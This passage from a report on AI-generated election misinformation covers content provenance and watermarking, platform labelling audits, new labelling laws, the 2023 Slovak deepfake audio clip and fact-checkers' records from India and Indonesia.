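3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the camera's maker.
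4. An editor crops the picture. The editing software adds an entry for the crop, keeps the earlier record, hashes the new version and signs it with its own key.
5. A reader's app recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and displays the history.

An AI generator goes through the same steps, but its assertion states that AI made the file.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a file's provenance record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the picture shows what people think it shows. A camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake will still produce a validly signed photograph. Devices can also have flaws. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture it had not taken.

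The signature doesn't verify a caption either, but the signed date may show that the caption is false. If the old video of workers carrying ballot boxes had Content Credentials, anyone could see that it was four years old. A missing record proves little, because many genuine files never had one and anyone can delete one.

### How watermarks differ

Content Credentials are attached to a file, whereas a watermark is part of the picture, sound or text itself. Google's SynthID changes an image in ways too small to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. In text, the generator picks certain words slightly more often, so the detector needs a fairly long passage to find the signal.

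Copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can delete its descriptive metadata, so Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* recommends adding a watermark as well. A watermark can survive ordinary compression and resizing, but heavy editing or re-recording may weaken it too much for the detector to find.

Access to detectors has improved. In October 2025, the public could use neither Google's SynthID detector nor OpenAI's equivalent, the Post reported. By September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues could check files for free through Google's Gemini and OpenAI's tool. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on AI transparency.

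Each detector reads only the marks it was built for. If Google's detector finds nothing in a video, the video may still come from a generator that uses another watermark or none. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, notes that fact-checkers have to upload a file to each company's system in turn. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI labels* page reported finding detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies and fooling all but one of those detectors. When a detector is public, a forger can also use it to check whether a mark is still there.

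### Who adds the visible label

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, say they look for marks in uploaded files. Platforms also ask uploaders to disclose AI use, but someone who wants to deceive voters has no reason to.

Platforms used to depend heavily on uploaders to disclose AI content honestly. *Agentic AI Accounts*, a 2025 AI Forensics study of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content, found that the accounts left about half of their AI posts unlabelled and that TikTok itself had labelled fewer than 1.4%. By August 2026, uploaders had added only 37% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram. The platforms had added most of the rest.

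Disclosure rules for uploaders still vary by platform. Instagram requires uploaders to disclose realistic AI video and audio but not images, and X has no explicit requirement. Labels can also be hard to notice. On Instagram, only 60% were directly visible, while the others appeared in the post's description, one or two taps away.

### Testing platforms with marked files

The simplest way to test a platform's labelling is to upload files known to be AI-generated and count the labels. Indicator did this with 516 posts in October 2025. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. The same month, the Post uploaded one video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, but viewers had to open the description to see this, and it did not mention AI.

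Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). Rijsbosch and colleagues used 17 files from ten AI tools, and every file showed a person walking down a street.

| Audit | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest did best, with 55% |
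| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | YouTube only |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

The different files explain part of Instagram's rise from 14% to 82%, but probably not all of it. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. TikTok still missed both OpenAI files. The September test was so small that a few different results would change these percentages a lot, and all its uploads to each platform came from a single new account.

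Many of the failures occurred because platforms did not read the same metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that, in March, Instagram seemed to read the AI field in IPTC's own photo metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could handle only the simpler C2PA records from OpenAI, so it missed Google's. IPTC recommends that every generator add both kinds of metadata. Platforms could also add support for both, which seems achievable for companies of this size.

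In May 2026, YouTube introduced its own detection system, and in September it labelled a video from the AI company Luma that carried only a visible watermark. Such systems could catch files with no machine-readable mark, but they also produce the false alarms that make automatic detection risky at scale. YouTube lets uploaders remove a label that came from this system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

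### Labels on real posts

Upload tests are a best case, because the testers leave the marks in place. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts, and three of the researchers classified a random 500. Among the 400 found with keywords such as "war" and "trump", 43 met the EU's definition of a deepfake, which also covers invented people and scenes that could plausibly be real. Platform labels appeared on 14 of the 43 (33%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 48%. The researchers also required clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

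AI labels may be less common on misleading content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the misinformation posts it sampled on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. More than 83% of these AI posts carried no label, according to a summary from the Social Science Research Council.

Even 17% coverage could be useful if the labels appeared on upload (r = 1). An AI label would then need to prevent only about 5% of sharing to match the 0.8% in the first row of the model's table, though only for AI-generated misinformation. But experiments suggest that labels mentioning only AI do little to discourage people from engaging with a post.

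Platforms also remove synthetic media or show it to fewer people, and label counts leave out those actions. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) examined 153 million moderation reports that platforms filed under "synthetic media" in an EU database. Removal and demotion were much more common than labelling. However, the database can't be used to measure how often platforms label AI content, because they may not report every label. Platforms may also have acted on content in this category for reasons other than its being synthetic.

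### One file's journey to a private chat

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video of a polling station with a "closed" sign on its door, and the tool attaches Content Credentials and embeds a watermark. The Content Credentials can disappear as soon as the person saves the video. For The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter right-clicked on a Sora video, chose "Save as" and got a copy with no Content Credentials.

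If the record survives this step, the platform may still delete it, as all eight platforms in the Post's test did. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads a year later, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, and YouTube did so for some. This is good practice because the next platform can read the new mark even if the original is gone.

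Someone then downloads the video and forwards it to a neighbourhood chat, where the group sees it without the platform's label. Messaging apps often compress video, which creates a new file, and the attached record disappears unless the app copies it across. None of these audits followed a file into a messaging app, so it is hard to say how often the record is lost.

The watermark may still be there, but to find it, a member of the group would have to suspect the video and know which detector to use. A tipline could instead run every available detector on each file that people forward. A positive result would establish within seconds that AI made the file, but staff would still have to find out whether the polling station was open.

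### Tools and devices

Most of the popular AI tools now mark their output. In the September tests, 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark, and the other two came from Luma. But files from Kling AI and HappyHorse had only ordinary metadata and a visible logo, which are much easier to remove than a good watermark.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a larger gap because a user can switch off the marking step or use a version that never had one. Commercial tools also have gaps. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials, the Post reported. People making harmless videos will mostly keep the default settings, but a propagandist can choose a tool that adds no mark.

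Signing genuine footage depends on cameras and phones. Sony and Nikon belong to C2PA, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photos by default. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 and has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*. That figure doesn't measure how many AI videos TikTok missed.

### The Munich accord

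On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. They agreed to work on provenance and detection tools, respond to deceptive AI content on their services and tell the public what they were doing. The accord was voluntary, set no numerical targets and did not require independent checks.

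Evidence from elections suggests that the accord did not lead to reliable labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite small audits, the first in 2024, in which the research group AI Forensics found that most AI-generated posts in electoral contexts were unlabelled. The audits did not measure detection or the removal of deceptive content, which the accord also covered.

The accord applied only to 2024, so the later audits do not test it, but they show that little had changed by October 2025. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI labelling law, told Indicator that its March 2026 results showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is too harsh on the AI developers, since most of them now mark their files, but it is fair criticism of platforms that ignored marks from their own tools.

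### The law in December 2026

Legislators have started to replace these promises with obligations, which take effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 February 2026 | India's labelling rules for platforms |
| 2 August 2026 | EU marking rules for new AI systems and disclosure rules for deepfakes; California's rules for large AI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU marking rules for AI systems already on the market before 2 August |
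| 1 January 2027 | California's rules for large platforms and websites that host AI models |
| 1 January 2028 | California's rules for new cameras, phones and recorders |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this. This disclosure rule would cover a campaign's video but not one that a private individual makes for personal, non-professional purposes. A July 2026 amendment gave older systems four more months, until December, to add marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

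A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its signatories agree to combine signed metadata with a watermark and to offer free detection. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detectors work together, so that fact-checkers don't have to try every company's tool. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, ByteDance and Midjourney are not on the list but must still follow the law.

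The AI Act requires the makers of AI systems to mark AI-generated output, but does not require platforms to keep or display the marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and suggests labels as one way to do it. The AI Act's marking duty also covers open-source AI systems, but Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* notes that the Commission distinguishes these systems from components such as models. The rules could therefore be hard to apply to a model that someone downloads and runs at home.

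California's law covers more stages between a file's creation and its display to users. AI providers with over a million monthly users must embed hidden marks, offer a visible one and supply a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These duties were due to start in January 2026, but California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed them until August and added rules for large platforms from January 2027. Those platforms must detect standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly delete the data where keeping it is technically feasible. The platform rules cover messaging services that let someone send content to more than 100 people at once, so they could protect marks in some large chat groups.

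During the November 2026 midterms, large AI providers had to mark their files, but California did not yet require platforms to read the marks. The California rules also would not have forced campaigns to disclose AI in their own videos, which many failed to do.

Another California bill on inspecting provenance data, AB 2713, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026) summarises an April version that would have let platforms offer the data as a separate download. People could then inspect the data, but it would no longer be attached to the file.

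India puts more responsibility on platforms. Rules adopted in February 2026 require them to ensure that realistic synthetic media carry a clear label. Large platforms must also ask uploaders whether they used AI and take reasonable steps to check the answer. The rules cut the time platforms have to comply with a government removal order from 36 hours to three, which could matter more than the label in the last days of a campaign. The shorter deadline also leaves very little time to contest a mistaken order.

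### Marking fakes or signing genuine footage

Supporters of provenance often argue that marking fakes works only if nearly all of them carry marks, while signing genuine footage helps even if few people do it. To test both claims, suppose that a tipline receives 100 clips, half fake and half genuine, and that all marks and signatures are reliable. The table shows how likely a clip with no mark or signature is to be fake.

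| Adoption | If AI tools mark fakes | If cameras sign genuine clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |

At 10% adoption, the staff can infer almost nothing from a missing mark under either system, but they can identify five fakes by their marks or five genuine clips by their signatures. So partial marking is useful too, and the first claim is too strong if it means that marks are worthless until nearly every fake has one. It is right that unmarked clips remain doubtful until adoption is very high. The implied truth effect may even lead viewers to trust unmarked fakes more.

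People who want to deceive will avoid marks, so the most harmful fakes will be the last to carry them. The better argument for signing is that people who want to be believed have a reason to do it. An election office can sign a video about polling hours, and a news agency can sign its footage of a candidate's speech. If the candidate later calls the footage a deepfake, the signature makes that claim much harder to sustain.

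Partial signing is less useful for verifying the leaked or secret recordings that politicians have most reason to deny, because the people who make them may be hiding their identity or using phones that don't support signing. Platforms can also delete signatures from genuine footage, just as they delete marks from AI files. Signing is therefore the more promising choice for official sources and newsrooms, but only if viewers can see the record or follow a link to it.

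### Privacy and exclusion

The privacy objection is strongest for people who film abuses. A volunteer who records someone intimidating voters may not want the file to contain a name, a location or a device number that links it to other videos. The standard doesn't require a person's name, and a camera can sign files with a key that identifies only the camera's manufacturer. The EU code encourages companies to leave private information out of the marks, or to store it separately if a user asks to include it. California's rule against deleting provenance data covers only data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user.

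These answers are good but incomplete. California's definition of personal provenance data leaves out anything inside a digital signature, which could identify the signer. Its camera rules require manufacturers to give users a choice about the hidden record, but the record is on by default, so people who don't want it have to know about the setting before they film.

Others worry about people whose footage has no signature. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at the Open University, described to the Post a potential dystopia where all footage "has to be mistrusted until it can be positively authenticated". This would hurt small newsrooms that cannot afford new equipment and people with older phones. The usual reply is that viewers should draw no conclusion from a missing signature. That advice is reasonable at low adoption, when an unsigned clip in the example is 53% likely to be fake,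 but it becomes hard to follow at 90% adoption, when the likelihood is 91%.

Fact-checkers can reduce this harm by continuing to verify unsigned footage in other ways, such as matching buildings and shadows or finding a second recording. California's camera rules apply only to models first produced for sale from 2028, so fact-checkers will see plenty of unsigned footage for years.

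## The fake recording before Slovakia's 2023 election

Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, although the fake recording is often listed among AI fakes from the 2024 elections. Two days before the vote, a clip lasting two minutes and 13 seconds began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how the party was buying votes in Roma settlements. The conversation never took place. Someone had faked both voices with AI and played them over two still photographs, with subtitles because the sound was poor. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, led by former prime minister Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

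### Thursday, 28 September

The International Press Institute (IPI), a press freedom group, reconstructed the day's events from the file's metadata and from posts. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) gives the time when AFP began its check.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
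| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:45 | AFP, Meta's fact-checking partner in Slovakia, begins its check |
| 15:58 | Tódová's newspaper, Denník N, posts a short denial |
| About 16:00 | The clip spreads on TikTok and mailing lists |
| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |

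The newspaper's denial came 53 minutes after Marček's post, and AFP's analysis 6 hours 46 minutes after. The delays from Harabin's Telegram post were 3 hours 53 minutes and 9 hours 46 minutes. This was quick for fact-checking. In the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check appeared four days after the rumour.

However, the denial was on the newspaper's own page, so someone who saw only Marček's post would have missed it. Facebook flagged the post after AFP's analysis, so the delay for those viewers was at least 6 hours and 46 minutes.

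That morning, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, that the United States was interfering in the election on behalf of Progressive Slovakia. IPI's text puts the report at 10:43, but its timeline puts it at 9:43, which it equates with 11:43 in Moscow. Moscow is only one hour ahead of Bratislava in September, so 10:43 is probably right. If so, the report came out after someone had made the file but before Harabin posted it. That order is relevant to whether there was coordination, but it doesn't prove there was. Daniel Milo, who ran the interior ministry's Center for Combating Hybrid Threats, saw similarities between the two messages but said he could not prove a connection.

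### A silence rule that bound the wrong people

Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote. This election silence is meant to give voters time to think without pressure, but it made a last-minute attack harder to answer. Neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the clip, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). So the police warned about AI fakes in general and did not name Šimečka.

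Despite the rule, Denník N called the clip a hoax and Šimečka dismissed it on X as "colossal, evident" nonsense, according to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). A correction still had all of Friday to spread, but broadcasters, which could have carried it to people who never saw Denník N's page, had to stay cautious.

People sharing the clip faced much weaker limits. ODIHR's *Slovak Republic Presidential Election 23 March and 6 April 2024* (2024), a report by the OSCE's election-monitoring office, explains that the silence covers traditional media and campaign events but not unpaid posts on social networks. The report covers the following year's election, when fact-checkers reported that more false information circulated during the silence than before it. Exempting corrections of fabricated material from the silence would remove much of this imbalance, though someone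 would have to decide quickly what counts as fabricated.

People can also leak genuine recordings just before a vote. The day before campaign silence began for Croatia's April 2024 parliamentary election, a weekly printed a secretly recorded speech by Andrej Plenković, leader of the HDZ party, according to SEE Check's *Elections and the use of AI*. Plenković did not dispute that it was real. If he had, voters would have had very little time to hear the evidence.

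### Meta's policy and the flag

Meta's policy on manipulated media covered videos edited to make people appear to say words they had never said, but not faked audio. Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* quotes a report that calls this a loophole. The Slovak clip was technically a video file, but it consisted of audio over a still image. Meta did not answer a request to remove it, according to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023).

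Fact-checkers could still label the clip, and AFP did so with a link to its article, but Marček's post remained online in November. Experiments find that such warning labels reduce both belief and sharing. But AFP could add the label only after finishing its analysis, and it had no reliable software for detecting faked audio. Its fact-checker Robert Barca consulted outside experts and listed passages where the intonation was unnatural.

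The Dial reports that TikTok was the first platform to respond, in the early afternoon, and that Meta was blocking posts by late evening. That time for TikTok is hard to reconcile with IPI's chronology, in which the clip reached TikTok at about 16:00. Telegram left the clip up. The state's hybrid threats centre later called the platforms' responses during the campaign slow and inadequate. It had reported one video to Meta 48 times, and Meta dealt with just over half of the reports, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, Slovakian centre for combating hybrid threats regrets ineffectiveness of measures* (2023).

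### From a hidden account to chain emails

Harabin had forwarded the clip from a Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", which is private, so the clip can't be traced further. His post got over 13,000 views. Marček then shared the clip on two personal Facebook accounts, where it got about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. An anonymous account would have struggled to reach the audience that these known politicians did. Tódová told The Dial she had laughed the clip off as absurd until she saw well-known figures sharing it.

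Fact-checkers could see only part of the clip's spread. CrowdTangle, then Meta's monitoring tool, covered public pages, public groups and verified profiles, but not ordinary personal accounts. Kőváry Sólymos found only 20 posts about the clip on it, some of them warnings that the clip was fake. Keyword searches also tend to miss posts that contain only sound or video. AFP learned of Marček's posts from contacts among disinformation experts, not from Meta.

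The clip also spread by chain email, together with a transcript. No platform can attach a correction to an email once it has been delivered. In an August 2023 survey, 55% of Slovaks said they got chain emails at least weekly, according to KInIT's *Three quarters of Slovaks perceive the spread of disinformation as a threat*.

### What faster checking could have done

The campaign did not see a large volume of synthetic media. The AI Incident Database lists a few other fakes, including a clip of 26 September in which an imitation of Šimečka's voice promised to raise beer prices by 70% to 100%. AFP started checking the recording 40 minutes after Marček's post, so a backlog was not the problem, and the check took about six hours.

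Faster checking would still have helped. Marček's posts alone drew about half of the clip's known Facebook views, so an early flag on them would have reached many people. If software had cut AFP's six hours to one, the analysis would have appeared at about 16:45. But the slow part was establishing that the voices were fake, which the software of the time could not reliably do. Even an instant verdict would have left the clip unmarked on Telegram and in emails, and broadcasters would still have been under the silence rule.

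A single fake recording got past the checkers because of when it appeared and where it spread. Doubling AFP's staff might have shortened one of the delays, but it would not have changed the law, Meta's policy or Telegram's willingness to act. An attacker who understands these limits has little need to produce many fakes.

### How many voters heard it

Barca estimated that the clip had more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 on Instagram. The Dial reports these figures as numbers of people, but Kőváry Sólymos quotes them as views, and one person can view a clip several times. The counts may also include views after the polls closed.

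Turnout was 68.51% (Martínek, 2023, *Parliamentary Elections in Slovakia*), or roughly 3 million votes. If each of the 130,000 views came from a different voter before the election, about 4% of voters heard the clip on these two platforms. The true share there was probably lower, but an unknown number of voters would also have heard it through emails, Telegram and private messages.

### Whether it swung the election

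Smer won almost 23% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia just under 18%. The gap was about 150,000 votes, according to Digitalis' *Slovakia's shock election*. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the clip would have had to switch 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for the whole gap. That is 58% of the clip's 130,000 views. Even if hidden channels had tripled the audience to 390,000, the clip would have had to switch 19% of that audience. Paid political advertising has a far smaller effect. Many followers of Harabin or Marček were already unlikely to vote for Progressive Slovakia.

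Fico needed coalition partners to govern, so the outcome didn't depend only on which party came first. ODIHR's count of the opposition's seats implies that the coalition had 79 of 150, three more than a bare majority. Losing four seats, equivalent to at most about 80,000 votes, would have ended its majority. A smaller shift could have been enough, because the smallest coalition party won only ten seats and so can't have been far above the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. Losing a few tens of thousands of votes might have kept it out. Even that would be a very large effect for one clip, but the claim that it changed the outcome is less absurd than the gap between the two leading parties suggests.

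Much of the argument that the clip decided the result relied on exit polls, which had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that the polls probably understated Fico's support because distrustful Fico voters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The exit polls were also taken after people had voted, two days after the clip appeared, so they should already have included any votes it changed. The difference between the polls and the count is therefore not evidence of the clip's effect. Before the vote, most analysts had expected a narrow win for Fico, according to a Guardian article quoted in IPI's material.

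De Nadal and Jančárik also point to longer-running causes. Pro-Kremlin websites and accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010 and had cast doubt on the 2019 and 2020 elections. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. Many felt a historical affinity with Russia, and support for Ukraine had weakened as energy costs and refugee numbers rose. Fico's message therefore had a large audience even without the recording.

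Low trust helps explain how Fico could win without the clip, but it also means that many listeners were ready to believe a story about stolen votes and to doubt a newspaper that denied it. De Nadal and Jančárik accept this and describe conditions before the election as fertile ground for the deepfake. They reject the idea that the deepfake alone changed the result, but they don't claim it had no effect.

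They also warn against treating low public view counts as proof of low influence. Propagandists increasingly use messaging apps, where researchers can't measure exposure, and studies that find little misinformation often cover countries with more trusted media. Politicians can also increase a deepfake's influence by presenting it as genuine. This is the reverse of the liar's dividend, and politicians can easily avoid blame for it because they can always claim they were fooled.

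### The claim of a mobilising effect

A clip can also change an election by bringing out people who would otherwise not have voted. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters to Fico's benefit. Afifi draws on existing literature about populism and digital media, and describes the analysis as speculative and hypothetical because of the data available in early 2024.

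The hypothesis is plausible. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI that the beer clip led people to vote to stop the supposed price rise. But Hargaš was an interested party, and turnout figures alone can't confirm the hypothesis because a close and bitter contest also raises turnout. If mobilisation were the only effect, closing the gap would have required 150,000 extra Smer voters, more than the clip's known views on Facebook and Instagram.

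A proper test of the recording's effect would compare people who heard it with similar people who did not, ideally using voting intentions recorded before 28 September. The Dial reported that about 30% of voters were still undecided a week before the clip began to spread, so late changes of mind were possible. The evidence can't rule out a small effect, but it gives no good reason to believe the recording decided the election.

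### The investigation and the 2024 presidential election

Denník N reported the clip to the police on the day it appeared, and Tódová filed a criminal complaint. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office declined to open an investigation because, Tódová said, it saw no recognisable crime. But Women Press Freedom later reported that a prosecutor was investigating and that Tódová had testified on 6 March. The clip's creator was still unknown then, though Milo's working hypothesis was that Russia was responsible. Harabin told reporters he didn't remember sharing the clip, while his spokesman called sharing it a "private decision".

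AI fakes played a much smaller part in Slovakia's presidential election in March and April 2024 than they had in 2023. Messages portraying the opposition candidate, Ivan Korčok, as a warmonger were common, and the most prominent hoax claimed that he had collaborated with the communist secret police. Kiripolská and Barca (2024), in *How Fake Accounts Spread a Hoax in Slovakia’s Election Race*, traced most of the hoax's spread to a YouTube video by the businessman Zoroslav Kollár, who presented forged documents as proof. Facebook users shared the video and documents at least 9,500 times. On the most successful Facebook post about the hoax, roughly 40% of the accounts with visible comments were probably fake.

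Some AI-generated content did circulate. KInIT reports that an AI-generated image of an American passport in Korčok's name went viral. A deepfake of Fico promoting an investment scam also reached 22% of Slovaks, but only 7% of the population thought it was real.

The secret-police hoax was much more convincing. In a February survey, 36% of respondents believed false claims that Korčok had worked for the secret police and held an American passport. Kollár had posted the video on 28 January, almost eight weeks before the first round, so fact-checkers had far more time than in September 2023. AFP, the Slovak fact-checkers at Demagog.sk and two official archives exposed the documents as forgeries. Korčok lost the run-off to Peter Pellegrini, who won 53% of the vote.

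## Fact-checkers' records and voter surveys from India and Indonesia in 2024

Fact-checkers in India and Indonesia kept records throughout the 2024 national election campaigns. These records contain few deceptive AI fakes but a lot of ordinary misinformation, some of which kept spreading long after someone had checked it.

### What Indian fact-checkers found

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. In *2024 Elections Report*, Jacob (2024) sorted into categories 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published in English, Hindi and Bangla. Logically Facts (2024) did the same with 224 of its own. The categories differ slightly, but the results are very similar.

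| | BOOM | Logically Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 March to 31 May | 1 February to 4 June |
| Election fact-checks | 258 | 224 |
| Old or unrelated footage | 111 (43%) | 97 (43%) |
| Edited or doctored material | 53 (21%) | 72 (32%) |
| AI-generated material | 12 (5%) | 8 (4%) |

Nine of BOOM's 12 AI items were cloned voices. Days before Delhi voted, for example, two videos used the cloned voices of Hindi news anchors to report invented opinion polls that put one candidate ahead. Reusing old footage took even less work. One video of a man removing paper slips from a voting machine was shared with the claim that workers for the BJP, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, were rigging the vote in Manipur. BOOM had checked the same video in December 2022, when the caption placed it in Gujarat. An election officer there had explained that the man was following the normal procedure after a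 count.

These counts cover only the claims that two organisations chose to check and managed to settle, which may differ a lot from what Indians saw. Logically Facts warns that its editorial criteria may affect the trends in its data. Just over half of BOOM's checks concerned claims that verified accounts had shared, which are easy for fact-checkers to find. A reverse image search can expose old footage in minutes, whereas a suspected voice clone needs detection software that may give no clear answer. Fact-checkers may therefore have missed or abandoned a larger share of AI fakes than of other false claims. But public concern about deepfakes also gave them a good reason to publish every one they could prove.

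Only a very large number of missed fakes would change the overall pattern. If BOOM had caught only one AI fake in three, adding the other 24 would raise the AI share from 5% to 13%, and old footage would still account for 39%. Detection specialists also saw fewer fakes than they expected. Mayank Vatsa of the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, whose department built a deepfake detector, had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes. Jacob reports that the team processed 800 to 1,000 in three months.

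AI was more common in other kinds of misinformation than in misinformation about the national election. BOOM published 1,291 fact-checks in 2024, of which 108 concerned AI fabrications. Of these, 14 were about fake investment schemes, 12 about the national election and 12 about fake health products. AI fabrications were the subject of 4% of the 307 checks that BOOM eventually published on the election, compared with about 10% of its other checks. A likely reason is that a fraudster needs to show a celebrity endorsing a product they have never mentioned, while a political attack can usually start from a real clip.

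Some people wrongly called videos deepfakes. Someone edited footage of the home minister, Amit Shah, so that he seemed to promise an end to quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. The BJP and several news organisations called the video a deepfake, but the editor had used only simple software, not AI. In another case, the BJP politician Dinesh Yadav and party leaders called a video of Yadav's remarks on unemployment a deepfake, but Logically Facts examined the original footage and found no manipulation. The claim about Yadav's video was an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake, though nobody measured whether voters believed it.

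### What circulated on WhatsApp

Fact-checkers' records contain little information about private chats, so Garimella and Chauchard (2024) asked WhatsApp users to donate their messages, a process they describe in *WhatsApp Explorer*. A field worker meets a volunteer in person, the volunteer scans a code, and software uploads messages from the volunteer's larger group chats without showing them to the field worker. The protocol excludes one-to-one conversations and small groups. Volunteers are paid. The other members of each group have not consented, so the software removes names, phone numbers and email addresses before storing anything.

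*India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) describes a study covering 500 users and 1,858 viral messages in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. It reports that 1% of the messages, or about 19, contained AI-generated content. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, a draft by Garimella that appears to describe the same project, gives somewhat different totals: about 400 volunteers, more than a million items from over 1,000 groups, and fewer than a dozen AI items among some 2,000 viral ones. Both put the AI share of viral messages at about 1% or less.

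A message counted as "viral" if WhatsApp had labelled it "forwarded many times", which happens after a chain of at least five forwards. The researchers examined every viral item by hand. The AI items included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims. They found no AI-written text, but Garimella acknowledges that such text is hard to recognise.

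The volunteers came from three villages and were not a random sample. A bigger limitation for studying the election is that the messages circulated between August and October 2023, and voting began almost six months later. Garimella gave a similar estimate during the campaign, saying that "maybe 1%" of the content seen so far was AI-generated, according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. A remark to a reporter deserves less weight than the published count.

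In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella describe a much larger collection that does cover the election. It contains 5.5 million messages that 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh donated between April and September 2024. They measured topics and harmful content, but not how much was made with AI. About 65% of the political messages were images or videos, and political videos were nine times as likely as political texts to be viral.

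Their results also suggest that software would struggle to monitor these chats even if it could read them. AI models recognised political content fairly well but scored only 0.26 at spotting misleading claims, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Correcting for the rarity of such claims raised the score to 0.54. Some of the models were small by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But the human annotators often disagreed, which limits how well any model can score.

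### Checked claims that kept spreading

Garimella also told the reporter that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding on WhatsApp had already been fact-checked. A smaller study, *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this share applies to viral misinformation rather than to all viral content. It used messages collected from 31 young Hindu men in a village in Jharkhand in mid-2023 and from 74 Indonesian students between March and July 2024.

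| | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 |
| Misinformation among them | 158 | 53 |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers had already covered | 60 (38%) | 17 (32%) |

The 60 Indian messages made up 38% of the viral misinformation but only 10% of all the viral messages. The Indonesian share may be too high, because the annotator used a government list of debunked hoaxes to help identify misinformation. Both samples are small and unrepresentative.

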